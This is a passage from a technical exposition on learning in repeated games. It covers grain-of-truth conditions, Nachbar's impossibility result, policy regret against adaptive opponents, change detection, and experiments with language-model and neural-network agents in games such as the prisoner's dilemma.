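1. Both choose south and collide. Each has now seen south once, which outweighs the half observation of north.
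2. Both expect south, so both choose north and collide again.
3. North is ahead again by half an observation, so both choose south.

The two agents collide in every round. Each applies Bayes' rule correctly but assumes that the other chooses by flipping a coin of unknown bias. Because each sees the other choose north half the time, it expects a success rate that approaches 50%, yet it never gets past. Their choices alternate perfectly. Over any even number of rounds $n$, this pattern has a probability of at most $2^{-n}$ under every such coin, but the agents never consider any other kind of opponent.

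### Kalai and Lehrer's condition

Kalai and Lehrer let each player hold beliefs about complete repeated-game strategies, including strategies that react and learn. Each player knows its own payoffs, updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and plays a best response to them. Kalai and Lehrer require each player's belief to give positive probability to any event that can happen under the strategies actually in use. This holds if each player's prior puts positive weight on the opponent's true strategy, which is called a grain of truth.

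Suppose the agent gives weight $w$ to the opponent's true strategy. Whatever happens, the agent's belief gave that record at least $w$ times its true probability, so the logarithm of the ratio between the two can never exceed $\ln(1/w)$. In expectation, the logarithm grows by at least $2\Delta^2$ in each round in which the predicted odds are wrong by $\Delta$ or more. The expected number of such rounds is therefore at most

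$$\frac{\ln(1/w)}{2\Delta^2}.$$

With $w = 1/2$, predictions are off by 0.1 or more in at most about 35 rounds on average. With 818 equally likely types, as on Zhu and Lin's largest map, this happens in at most about 335 rounds on average. The argument doesn't use stationarity. Accurate prediction depends on the assumption in the fourth row of the table, so an agent could put learning algorithms on its list and still learn to predict them.

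When players predict play accurately and best respond to their predictions, their play is close to that of a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. Kang's proof shows why this holds even if players stay wrong about how opponents would react to moves that nobody makes. One can construct other strategies that lead to the same play and in which each opponent would react as the player believes. These strategies are in equilibrium or very close to it.

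Sandroni and Werlang (1995), in *A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'*, point out that in a finitely repeated game the condition only ensures that players can apply Bayes' rule. In an infinitely repeated game it is stronger, because it also covers events that no one can observe in finite time. For example, an agent that initially considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely gives probability zero to the long-run share of heads being exactly 0.6. If the opponent's bias is 0.6, that event is certain, so the agent violates the condition even though its predictions still converge to the right odds. The condition is therefore sufficient for good prediction but not necessary.

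### Nachbar's objection

In *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, Nachbar (1996) asked whether players could meet the condition just by being open-minded. No prediction rule works against every opponent. For any rule that forecasts an opponent's next coin from the history, there is an opponent who shows heads whenever the rule gives heads a probability of at most one half, and tails otherwise. The forecast is then wrong by at least one half in every round. A player therefore cannot learn to predict every strategy, and the question is whether it can still learn to predict the one it will face.

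Suppose each player takes seriously some set of reasonably simple strategies and can learn to predict any of them. Nachbar requires the sets to be neutral, which means, among other things, that the same criteria apply to both players and that a trivial change to a strategy, such as swapping heads and tails, doesn't remove it from the set. Ideally, each player would have a best response within its own set, because then each would be playing a strategy the other can learn to predict.

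Matching pennies shows why this fails. Let $s$ be any deterministic strategy in the agent's set. The opponent could use the same rule to compute what $s$ will show next, then show the opposite. Call this strategy $s'$. It is hardly more complicated than $s$, so a neutral set for the opponent includes it. When $s$ meets $s'$, the agent loses every round, although it could average 0 by tossing a coin. If the agent could learn to predict $s'$, it would foresee the losses and stop using $s$. So either $s$ isn't a best response to the agent's belief, or the agent can't learn to predict $s'$. Randomising doesn't help, because a random strategy is a best response only if the deterministic strategies it mixes are best responses too.

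The same thing happens with each of the usual limits on complexity, not only when agents model each other as stationary or as remembering $K$ rounds. Nachbar's theorem implies that if the agent considers everything a finite computer program can do, no finite program can play its best response. The theorem holds for matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors and the battle of the sexes, however patient the players are. It also holds for other games in which neither player has an action that is always at least as good as the rest, if the players are impatient enough. In the published article, which has the same title, Nachbar (1997) states more starkly that each player chooses a strategy the other was certain it would not play. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, extends the theorem to a larger class of beliefs and games.

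Nachbar's theorem implies that caution alone can't guarantee that players learn to predict each other, so players who do learn this must have started with suitably matched beliefs. Nachbar doesn't claim that learning must fail, or even that failure is likely. The need for matched beliefs is a serious problem for Kalai and Lehrer's result as an explanation of how players reach equilibrium, but it is less serious for a designer who has good data about other drivers and doesn't need to derive their behaviour from first principles.

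Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, found a partial solution that requires players to be able to learn only the strategies that are optimal for their opponents, rather than every strategy in a broad set. This is possible in an important class of games that includes coordination games. According to Kang, the obstacle remains in games where each player would earn less by announcing its action in advance than the least it can earn when it knows the opponent's odds. In matching pennies, announcing heads or tails earns −1, while a player who knows the opponent's odds can always earn at least 0. In the corridor, announcing a wall earns 1, because the other person will choose the other wall, while the worst known odds allow only 0.5. Convergence is therefore possible in the corridor, but not for two people who follow the same deterministic rule from the same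 beliefs, since they will always choose the same wall.

### Reasoning agents with a list of strategies

Kang applies this theory to language models that play repeated games. Such models choose somewhat randomly, so Kang doesn't assume exact best responses. The agent draws one strategy for the opponent at random from its current belief, then plays a best response to that strategy. If its belief gives the strategies on its list probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the expected loss per round compared with the best policy under that belief is at most

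$$1 - \sum_k p_k^2.$$

With two strategies at 50% each, the limit is 0.5. It falls to 0.18 at 90% and 10%, and to about 0.02 at 99% and 1%, so the randomness stops mattering as evidence accumulates.

Kang proves that if every agent eventually plays nearly best responses and learns to predict the course of play, then from some round on their play is arbitrarily close to an equilibrium of the rest of the match. The theorem excludes games such as matching pennies. It covers strategies that use the full history, with bounded-memory opponents as a special case. For these opponents, an appendix restates the $K$-memory theorem and gives a test for when wrong types drop out of the belief. A wrong type drops out if the match keeps returning to some recent record after which that type and the true one have different odds of taking the next action. The more often the record comes up, the faster this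 happens. If the two types have biases of 0.6 and 0.4 in every round, the evidence reaches odds of 100 to 1 after about 57 rounds on average. If the biases apply only after a record that comes up in a tenth of the rounds, it takes about 570.

For the agents that draw strategies from a list, the theorem requires the opponent's true strategy to be on the list. When the opponent is an agent of the same kind, its true strategy is the whole procedure of updating, drawing and planning. A list of simple deterministic strategies doesn't contain that procedure, and an opponent that switches from one drawn strategy to another could play in a way that no strategy on the list allows. Kang also has to assume that agents keep following the plan they have drawn. Nachbar's objection therefore applies to the choice of list.

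In Kang's experiments, the designer wrote the list of strategies. Two copies of the open model Qwen 3.5-27B played five games, including a prisoner's dilemma and a game about product quality between a seller and a buyer. Each match lasted at least 200 rounds, and each condition had 20 matches. The model either chose an action directly with its reasoning switched off, predicted the opponent's next move and replied to it, or drew a strategy from the list and simulated several plans against it. Kang measured how often play in rounds 190 to 200 matched the target.

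| Target | Acts directly | Predicts one move, then acts | Draws a strategy, then plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one-round equilibrium or the cooperative path | 100% in four games, 0% in one | 100% | 100% |
| A named cooperative path | 0% | 0% | 99.5–100% |
| A named cooperative path, payoffs unknown | 0–10% | 0–15% | 73–79% |

In the second row, the agent that predicts only the opponent's next move never reached the cooperative path, because it cannot account for how its own move affects later rounds. This fits Kang's theory, which guarantees such agents only the equilibrium of a single round, which is mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma.

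The planning agents' success is harder to interpret because, for the named paths, the prompt described the cooperative strategy and told each agent to expect the other to follow it. Kang calls this a test of whether the model can carry out such a strategy once it has favourable beliefs. The planning agents also had simulations that the other agents lacked. The experiment therefore shows that a language model can sustain cooperation when someone else has supplied the grain of truth. It does not show whether two models built by different companies would each have the other's strategy on their own list.

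## What happens when the opponents do adapt?

An agent that treats its opponents as fixed may misjudge both how to play and how well it is doing. Its regret, or shortfall against the best alternative, depends on whether the comparison accounts for the opponents' reactions to that alternative.

### External regret and policy regret

Let $a_t$ and $b_t$ be the moves of the agent and the opponent in round $t$ of a repeated game with $n$ rounds. External regret compares the agent's total with that of the best single action, on the assumption that the opponent would have made the same moves anyway:

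$$\max_{a} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \big[ R_i(a, b_t) - R_i(a_t, b_t) \big].$$

Policy regret uses $b_t^{a}$, the move that the opponent would have made in round $t$ if the agent had played $a$ from the start:

$$\max_{a} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \big[ R_i(a, b_t^{a}) - R_i(a_t, b_t) \big].$$

Suppose an agent cooperates with tit-for-tat in every round of the prisoner's dilemma, without discounting. It earns $3n$. Tit-for-tat cooperated throughout, so defecting against the same moves would have earned $5n$, and the agent's external regret is $2n$. But tit-for-tat would have answered the first defection with one of its own, so always defecting would really have earned only $5 + (n-1)$. Neither action beats what the agent did, and its policy regret is 0. An agent that always defects gets the opposite scores. After 100 rounds against tit-for-tat:

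| Agent | Earned | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 300 | 200 | 0 |
| Always defects | 104 | 0 | 196 |

In this game, changing one cooperation to a defection adds 1 or 2 to the agent's total if the opponent's moves are held fixed. An agent that cooperates in $c$ rounds therefore has an external regret between $c$ and $2c$, and its regret per round can vanish only if it almost stops cooperating. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* that two players who both keep external regret low end up defecting, although two tit-for-tat players earn three times as much. According to *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018), external regret has no natural interpretation when the opponent adapts. If the opponent ignores the agent's moves, $b_t^a = b_t$, and external regret and policy regret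 agree.

The alternatives in the table are all constant actions. If the alternative can be any policy, the best response is to defect only in the last round, and cooperating throughout has a policy regret of 2, however long the match lasts.

### Holding an action long enough to see the reaction

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, studied policy regret in bandit problems, where the learner sees only the payoff of the action it chose. They proved that no algorithm can keep policy regret per round close to 0 against every opponent with unlimited memory. For opponents that remember only the last $m$ rounds, they showed how to convert any bandit algorithm with low standard regret into one with low policy regret.

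The conversion makes the agent hold each action for a block of rounds longer than the opponent's memory. Against tit-for-tat, a single defection after a cooperation earns 5, and the opponent retaliates one round later, when the agent may have switched actions. With blocks of ten rounds, the retaliation begins within the same block. Ten defections after a cooperative block earn $5 + 9 = 14$, while ten cooperations after a block of defections earn $0 + 27 = 27$, so an algorithm that compares whole blocks learns to cooperate.

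With $n$ rounds in blocks of length $\tau$, the agent makes $n/\tau$ decisions, so longer blocks give it fewer chances to learn. A standard algorithm loses about $\sqrt{n/\tau}$ blocks' worth of reward, or $\sqrt{n\tau}$ rounds' worth, while it learns. Up to $m$ rounds at the start of each block still reflect the previous action, which can add another $mn/\tau$ to the loss. For $m = 1$ and a million rounds, the two losses balance at $\tau = 100$, where each is about 10,000. Against an opponent that ignores the agent, a standard algorithm would lose only about 1,000. Some of this extra loss is unavoidable. Dekel and others proved in 2014 that policy regret in bandit problems can grow as fast as $n^{2/3}$.

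### Opponents that react from one match to the next

Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, extended policy regret to games with several states. The agent plays $M$ matches of $L$ steps and chooses a Markov policy $\pi^k$ before match $k$. The opponent answers with a Markov policy of its own, which may depend on all the agent's policies so far, including the current one. Within each match, then, the opponent ignores what has happened, much like the types on Zhu and Lin's lists, but it can still adapt between matches. Let $f_k$ be the opponent's response rule in match $k$ and $V(\pi, \mu)$ the agent's expected return when it plays $\pi$ against $\mu$. The policy regret is

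$$\max_{\pi} \sum_{k=1}^{M} \Big[ V\big(\pi, f_k(\pi, \dots, \pi)\big) - V\big(\pi^k, f_k(\pi^1, \dots, \pi^k)\big) \Big].$$

How fast this grows depends on how the opponent responds. In the table, $S$ is the number of states, and $A$ and $B$ are the numbers of actions available to the agent and the opponent. An opponent's memory is the number of recent matches, including the current one, whose policies it responds to. The bounds omit constants and logarithmic factors.

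| Opponent | Policy regret after $M$ matches |
|---|---|
| Remembers every match | at least $M$ in the worst case |
| Limited or no memory, but its rule changes between matches | at least $\sqrt{M (SA/J)^J}$ in the worst case, with $J$ possible policies |
| Remembers at least one match, and its rule never changes | at least $\min\{M, A^{LS}\}$ in the worst case |
| Remembers one match, never changes its rule, responds consistently | at most $L^3S^2AB + \sqrt{L^5SA^2BM}$ |
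| Remembers $m$ matches, never changes its rule, responds consistently | at most a term in $m$ plus a multiple of $\sqrt{M/d}$ |
| Remembers nothing and never changes its rule | that of learning a single-agent MDP |

The last row is the case that Zhu and Lin assume.

The first row uses an opponent that responds only to the agent's policy in the first match. If the agent opened with one particular policy, the opponent plays badly for the agent in every later match, and otherwise it plays well. An agent that opened with the punished policy can't undo that choice, so it loses a fixed amount in every later match. Its external regret is 0, because no policy does better against the opponent it now has. Nguyen-Tang and Arora make the opponent punish the agent's most likely opening policy. An agent that opens at random from a million policies would rarely be punished, but the opponent could instead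 punish a set of policies that the agent picks from at least half the time.

In the second row, the opponent need not react to the agent and may follow a fixed schedule of policies, one per match. The bound comes from the same hidden-policy problem as the seven guards at the door. If a random schedule causes a large regret on average, at least one fixed schedule must cause a regret that large. With $S = J = 10$ and $A = 5$, the agent needs on the order of $5^{10}$, or ten million, matches. The paper's overview omits the division by $J$, so it gives a larger bound than the proof supports.

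The opponent in the third row gives the agent a reward in the last step only if the agent's whole policy matches one secret policy, and it treats all others alike. With five states, two actions and four steps, the agent may have to try $2^{20}$ policies, about a million. Seeing the opponent's policy after each match doesn't help, although it does help reduce external regret, because the opponent's reply to one policy is no evidence about its reply to another. The proof also requires the opponent to know what the agent would do in states that the match never reaches. A rival who can read the agent's code might know this, but a driver who meets the agent at a bridge would not.

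### When similar policies get similar replies

The results in the fourth and fifth rows assume a condition that rules out such passwords, which Nguyen-Tang and Arora call consistency. If two of the agent's policies act the same way in some state at some step, the opponent must respond to both in the same way there. The agent can then learn the responses separately for each combination of step, state and action. The small game above has $4 \times 5 \times 2 = 40$ such combinations, compared with a million policies. The regret grows with $\sqrt{M}$, as it does in an ordinary MDP, and its leading term exceeds the lower bound for MDPs by a factor of $L\sqrt{AB}$, which is 8 in this example.

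If the opponent remembers several matches, it responds to a mixture of the agent's old and new policies for a while after each change. The algorithm for this case changes policy rarely and plays each new policy for $m - 1$ matches before collecting data. Its bound also depends on $d$, the smallest positive probability with which any policy reaches some state and takes some action there. Nguyen-Tang and Arora don't know whether this dependence is necessary. Neither algorithm is practical for large games, since both search through all the agent's policies.

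Nguyen-Tang and Arora argue that consistency is natural for opponents who pursue their own interests, but a sensible opponent often violates it. Suppose an agent sets the price inside a shop, and a customer in the street decides whether to enter. A customer who knows the agent's policy enters only if the price is low. The agent does the same thing in the street whether its policy sets a low price or a high one, so consistency would require the customer to enter equally often in both cases. This customer belongs in the third row of the table, where there is no general guarantee of fast learning. The shop can avoid the problem by putting the price in the window, because the price is then part of the state when the customer decides.

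Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, covers games in which both players see only noisy signals of the state. The opponent remembers the agent's last $m$ policies, and a small change in the agent's behaviour, as the opponent sees it, must cause at most a proportionally small change in the opponent's response. The agent's signals must also reveal enough about the hidden state within a few steps. Under these conditions, the policy regret grows with $\sqrt{M}$. Arora proves that no algorithm can improve on this growth, even against a fixed opponent without memory.

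The opponent's memory adds only about $mL \log M$ to the bound, because the algorithm rarely changes policy. It keeps each policy for an epoch, which ends early if the data contradict the model behind the policy. The maximum length doubles from one epoch to the next. If none ends early, a million matches contain about 20 epochs, so the agent needs about 200 matches to adjust to an opponent that remembers ten. Arora also covers opponents who never forget completely, provided that the influence of old matches fades geometrically. But the smoothness condition excludes the shop's customer, who sees no difference in the agent's behaviour in the street.

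### Short memories that hold long grudges

Limiting how many rounds an opponent remembers doesn't always limit how long it reacts. Grim can punish a single defection forever with one round of memory, because it remembers its own last move and defects again if that move was a defection. An opponent that remembers only the agent's moves can't prolong a punishment this way.

This affects what an agent can hope to achieve. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues prove that an opponent or an alternative policy with unrestricted memory can make low policy regret impossible in repeated games. They show that a one-round limit isn't enough either, because players can encode older events in their moves. They propose a limit on the influence of the past instead. Suppose two histories share the same last $\ell$ rounds and differ before that. For some constant $\delta$ below 1, the probabilities that a player gives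 to an action after these two histories may differ by at most a factor of

$$1 - \delta^{\ell + 1}.$$

Older differences must therefore matter less and less. Tit-for-tat violates the condition because the last round alone can change its probability of cooperating from 1 to 0. A noisy version that cooperates with probability 0.9 after the other player cooperates and 0.1 after the other player defects satisfies it with $\delta = 8/9$.

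One of their algorithms needs $\delta \le 1/8$ when there are two players, which excludes most useful reciprocity. An opponent that reacts only to the agent's last move could then, at its most reciprocal, cooperate with probability 53% after a cooperation and 47% after a defection. By defecting, the agent would gain at least 1.47 now and lose at most 0.27 in the next round. Another algorithm uses the last few rounds as the state and covers the noisy tit-for-tat above, against which cooperating is the best response in the long run. It requires the opponents to change their strategies only slowly and to give every action some minimum probability.

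Powers and Shoham face the same difficulty in *Learning against opponents with bounded memory*. Their guarantee covers only opponents who either react to the agent's moves alone or give each action a minimum probability after every history. That minimum matters in practice. If an opponent who has started to defect returns to cooperation with probability only 0.01 after each cooperation by the agent, the agent needs on the order of 100 rounds of cooperation to distinguish this opponent from one who always defects.

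### Networks that learn during the match

These results all concern one agent learning against a given kind of opponent. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) studied several agents learning at once. Their agents are small recurrent neural networks that receive the full history of a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs are those of the donation game with $b = 2$ and $c = 1$, so both players get 1 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1.

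A network plays another learning network in half of its training matches and a fixed 1-memory policy in the other half. The fixed policy's probabilities of cooperating come from a uniform distribution. The network is not told which kind of opponent it faces, so it has to infer this from the opponent's moves.

The best reply differs among random opponents. Against an opponent that reacts only to the agent's last move, defecting gains 1 now, while the opponent's cooperation in the next round is worth 2. Cooperating is therefore better in the long run only if it raises the probability of that cooperation by more than one half. If the opponent's probabilities of cooperating after a cooperation and after a defection are both random, this is true of one opponent in eight. A network that always defected would do well against most of these opponents but miss the gains from cooperating with the rest.

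Weis and colleagues trained the networks in two ways. The first was A2C, a standard reinforcement learning method that adjusts a policy directly towards higher reward. The second, which they introduced, trains a network to predict moves and rewards, then chooses actions by simulating 15 rounds ahead with those predictions. Learners came to cooperate with each other under both methods.

They then made two changes to the training, one at a time, and the learners ended in mutual defection both times. The first change removed the random opponents. The second kept them but told the network whom it was facing, by giving it either the probabilities in a random opponent's policy or a marker for another learner. For the prediction method, removing the random opponents also changed the matches on which the network first trained, so that comparison changes two things. This doesn't apply to A2C, which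 had no such initial training.

To explain the cooperation, Weis and colleagues broke the process into steps:

1. They trained a network only against random 1-memory opponents. It learned to recognise the opponent's policy during the match and to move to a best response.
2. They froze this network and trained a new one against it. The new network learned extortion in the sense of Press and Dyson, where an opponent makes cooperating the other player's best option but keeps the larger share of the gains.
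3. They let two networks trained in this way play and learn against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation, first within matches and then, as training updated the weights, from one match to the next.

The second step shows how an adaptive opponent can extort a network that treats it as one of many fixed ones. The frozen network has learned to identify which 1-memory policy it faces and give the matching reply. A new agent can imitate a policy that rewards cooperation, which gets the frozen network to cooperate, while cooperating less itself. With A2C, the new agent earned about 1.25 per round, more than it would under mutual cooperation, which leaves at most 0.5 for the frozen network. With the prediction method, it earned only about 0.9, so it gained relative to the frozen network but would have done slightly better under full cooperation.

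According to Weis and colleagues, the random opponents in the mixed pool favor networks that adapt during a match, but adapting also leaves a network open to extortion. When two learners try to extort each other, both end up cooperating more. A network that already knows whom it faces has no need to adapt during the match, so the other learner has no adaptation to influence.

The third step was less reliable with A2C. With some random seeds, pairs of extorting networks moved towards cooperation and later fell back to mutual defection. The cooperation in the mixed pool held up across ten seeds, but these were networks with 128 hidden units playing a single game with two actions. Weis and colleagues suggest that large language models could learn to cooperate in the same way, because they already adapt to what they read and train on varied material. Their experiments don't test this. Kang's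 language models did sustain cooperation, but their prompt had described the cooperative strategy.

Earlier methods built the opponent's learning into the agent by hand. In one approach, which began with LOLA, the agent calculates how its own moves change the opponent's next learning update. The agent needs to know the opponent's learning rule, and its calculation is inconsistent if the opponent makes the same kind of calculation. In another approach, the agent plans over many of the opponent's updates, which requires the opponent to learn quickly and naively while the agent changes slowly. Weis and colleagues list a 2025 method for language models under each approach, one by Piche and co-authors and one by Segura and co-authors.

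### Noticing that the opponent has changed

An agent that expects its opponent to be stationary most of the time can watch for signs of a change. A simple detector works for the opponent described earlier, who shows heads with probability 0.8 for 50 rounds and 0.2 after that. The agent keeps a score that rises by 1 with each tail and falls by 1 with each head, but never below 0. When the score reaches 5, the agent concludes that the opponent's strategy has changed and discards its old record.

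Starting from a score of 0, the detector takes about eight rounds on average to detect the change. While the coin still favours heads, it raises a false alarm about once in 2,265 rounds. With a threshold of 3, the delay falls to between four and five rounds, but false alarms come about every 135 rounds. The discounted average from the earlier example recovered about as quickly, in seven rounds, but could never become precise against a steady opponent, whereas an agent with a detector can use every observation since the last alarm.

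A detector like this needs a rough description of what a change would look like, and it is best at finding sudden ones. An opponent that learns may change a little in every round. Yu, Jiang and colleagues note in *Model-Based Opponent Modeling* that a model fitted to such an opponent's past play always lags behind. Their agent tries to anticipate the changes. It fits a model to the opponent's past moves, simulates the opponent's best reply to the agent's own policy and adjusts the model towards that reply. It repeats this to produce a series of models, each looking one step further ahead, and mixes them according to how well each predicts the opponent's recent moves. In their experiments it outperformed the alternatives they tried, especially against opponents that were learning or reasoning about the agent. However, simulating the replies requires knowing the opponent's rewards, which is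 easy only when the players' interests are exactly opposed or identical.

An agent may also want to test whether its opponent reacts to it. Suppose the opponent in matching pennies copies the agent's previous coin with probability 0.6 and otherwise shows the other side. If the agent always shows heads, the opponent shows heads about 60% of the time and looks like a biased coin, however long the agent watches. If the agent tosses a fair coin instead, the opponent's coins also look fair, but they match the agent's previous coin in about 60% of rounds. After 100 rounds, a 60% match rate is two standard errors above the 50% expected from a stationary opponent.

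The agent therefore has to vary its own play to find out whether anyone is reacting to it. Powers and Shoham require it to do so at the start of the match. The test becomes more demanding when the opponent may have a long memory, because the agent has many more possible records to compare. Chakraborty and Stone's algorithm needs only an upper limit on the opponents' memory, and it comes close to a best response against opponents within that limit.

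### Choosing among prepared policies

An agent can also prepare a set of policies in advance and choose between them during the match. In *Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games*, Kalanther, Bharvirkar and colleagues (2026) found that identifying the opponent and using the policy trained against it can be a poor way to choose, even when the opponent never changes during the match.

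In their game, two pursuers try to catch an evader on a 25×25 grid with obstacles that block the view. The evader at level 0 follows a simple rule, and each player at a higher level is trained to respond to the other side's player one level below. There are nine evaders and nine matching pursuer policies. At the start of each match, the program draws an evader that the pursuers can't identify directly. At every step, the pursuers choose which of their nine policies to follow.

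A selector trained directly on reward did better than a classifier that guesses the evader's level and picks the matching policy. The selector's return was 19.8% higher when the classifier was trained on matches in which the pursuers never switched policies, and 11.2% higher when it was trained on matches in which it chose the pursuers' policies. The selector often chose a policy other than the matching one, and late in the match it chose the matching policy no more often than chance.

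Identifying the opponent more accurately would not have closed the gap. Kalanther and colleagues tested a version that learns the evader's true level at a set step and then switches to the matching policy. The later it learned the level, the worse it did, and when it learned late enough, it did worse than the reward-trained selector, which never learned the level. Each pursuer policy had trained from the usual starting positions and could play badly in situations that another policy had led to. An exact best response to a stationary opponent would not have this weakness in a game where everyone sees the state, because it is optimal from every state.

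The selector needed 60% fewer training steps to reach about the same return as a policy trained from scratch on the pursuers' basic moves. That figure excludes the training of the prepared policies, although much of that training was also needed to produce the evaders.

### Guarantees against any opponent

In a two-player zero-sum game, the agent can protect itself without identifying the opponent. The value of the game is the expected return that the agent can secure whatever the opponent does, and a stationary equilibrium policy secures it. This follows from the theorem about known stationary opponents, with the roles reversed. If the agent commits to a stationary policy, the opponent faces an induced MDP, so it can do no better by remembering or learning than it could with a stationary reply. No stationary reply can push the agent's return below the value of the game.

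In matching pennies, tossing a fair coin in every round guarantees an average of 0. But the agent also averages 0 against an opponent who shows heads with probability 0.7, when it could have won 0.4 per round. An agent that doesn't know the game's transition probabilities can still learn to secure the value. Nguyen-Tang and Arora cite an algorithm by Tian and colleagues whose shortfall from the value grows only with $\sqrt{M}$, whatever the opponent does.

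Powers and Shoham combine this kind of protection with an attempt to do better. Their algorithm aims to respond almost optimally to opponents in a chosen class, to do well against a copy of itself, and to earn at least about its security value against anyone else. The security value is the most that an agent can guarantee itself in one round. The algorithm starts by playing its part of an outcome that is good for both players and punishing the opponent for departing from it. It then checks whether the opponent's moves fit a policy with bounded memory and, if they do, plays a best response to that policy. If its average payoff ever falls clearly below the security value, it switches to the safe policy.

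In tests against other learning algorithms over 200,000 rounds, the algorithm did best in nearly every type of game and earned the most of any algorithm when it played against itself. It did less well in strictly competitive games such as matching pennies, where no deal can benefit both players.

The guarantee covers the average over the whole match, so a patient opponent can win back what it lost earlier. Suppose the opponent shows heads with probability 0.7 for 1,000 rounds of matching pennies, and the agent finishes them 400 points ahead. The opponent then starts to win every round, and the agent switches to the fair coin only when its average has fallen to −0.05. By then it has lost 474 rounds in a row and is 74 points behind.

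A stationary policy can also protect an agent that is unsure about its environment. Wang and Atia (2026), in *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, assume that each state and action has its own set of possible transition probabilities. At every step, an adversary who remembers the whole past sees the agent's action and then picks from that set. They show that one deterministic stationary policy comes within any chosen margin of the best worst-case average reward from every starting state, once the match is long enough. Using this model for games with simultaneous moves would make the agent too pessimistic. In matching pennies, an adversary who sees the agent's coin first wins every round, so the guarantee would be −1 instead of 0.

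Outside zero-sum games, the security value can be much less than the players could earn together. In the prisoner's dilemma it is 1 per round, which an agent can guarantee by always defecting. Tit-for-tat nearly matches this guarantee and can still cooperate. It earns 0 only when it cooperates and the opponent defects. After that it defects, earning 1 per round, until the opponent cooperates and it earns 5. Each 0 except possibly the last is therefore followed by a 5 that makes up for it, so tit-for-tat earns at least $n - 1$ in $n$ rounds against any opponent.
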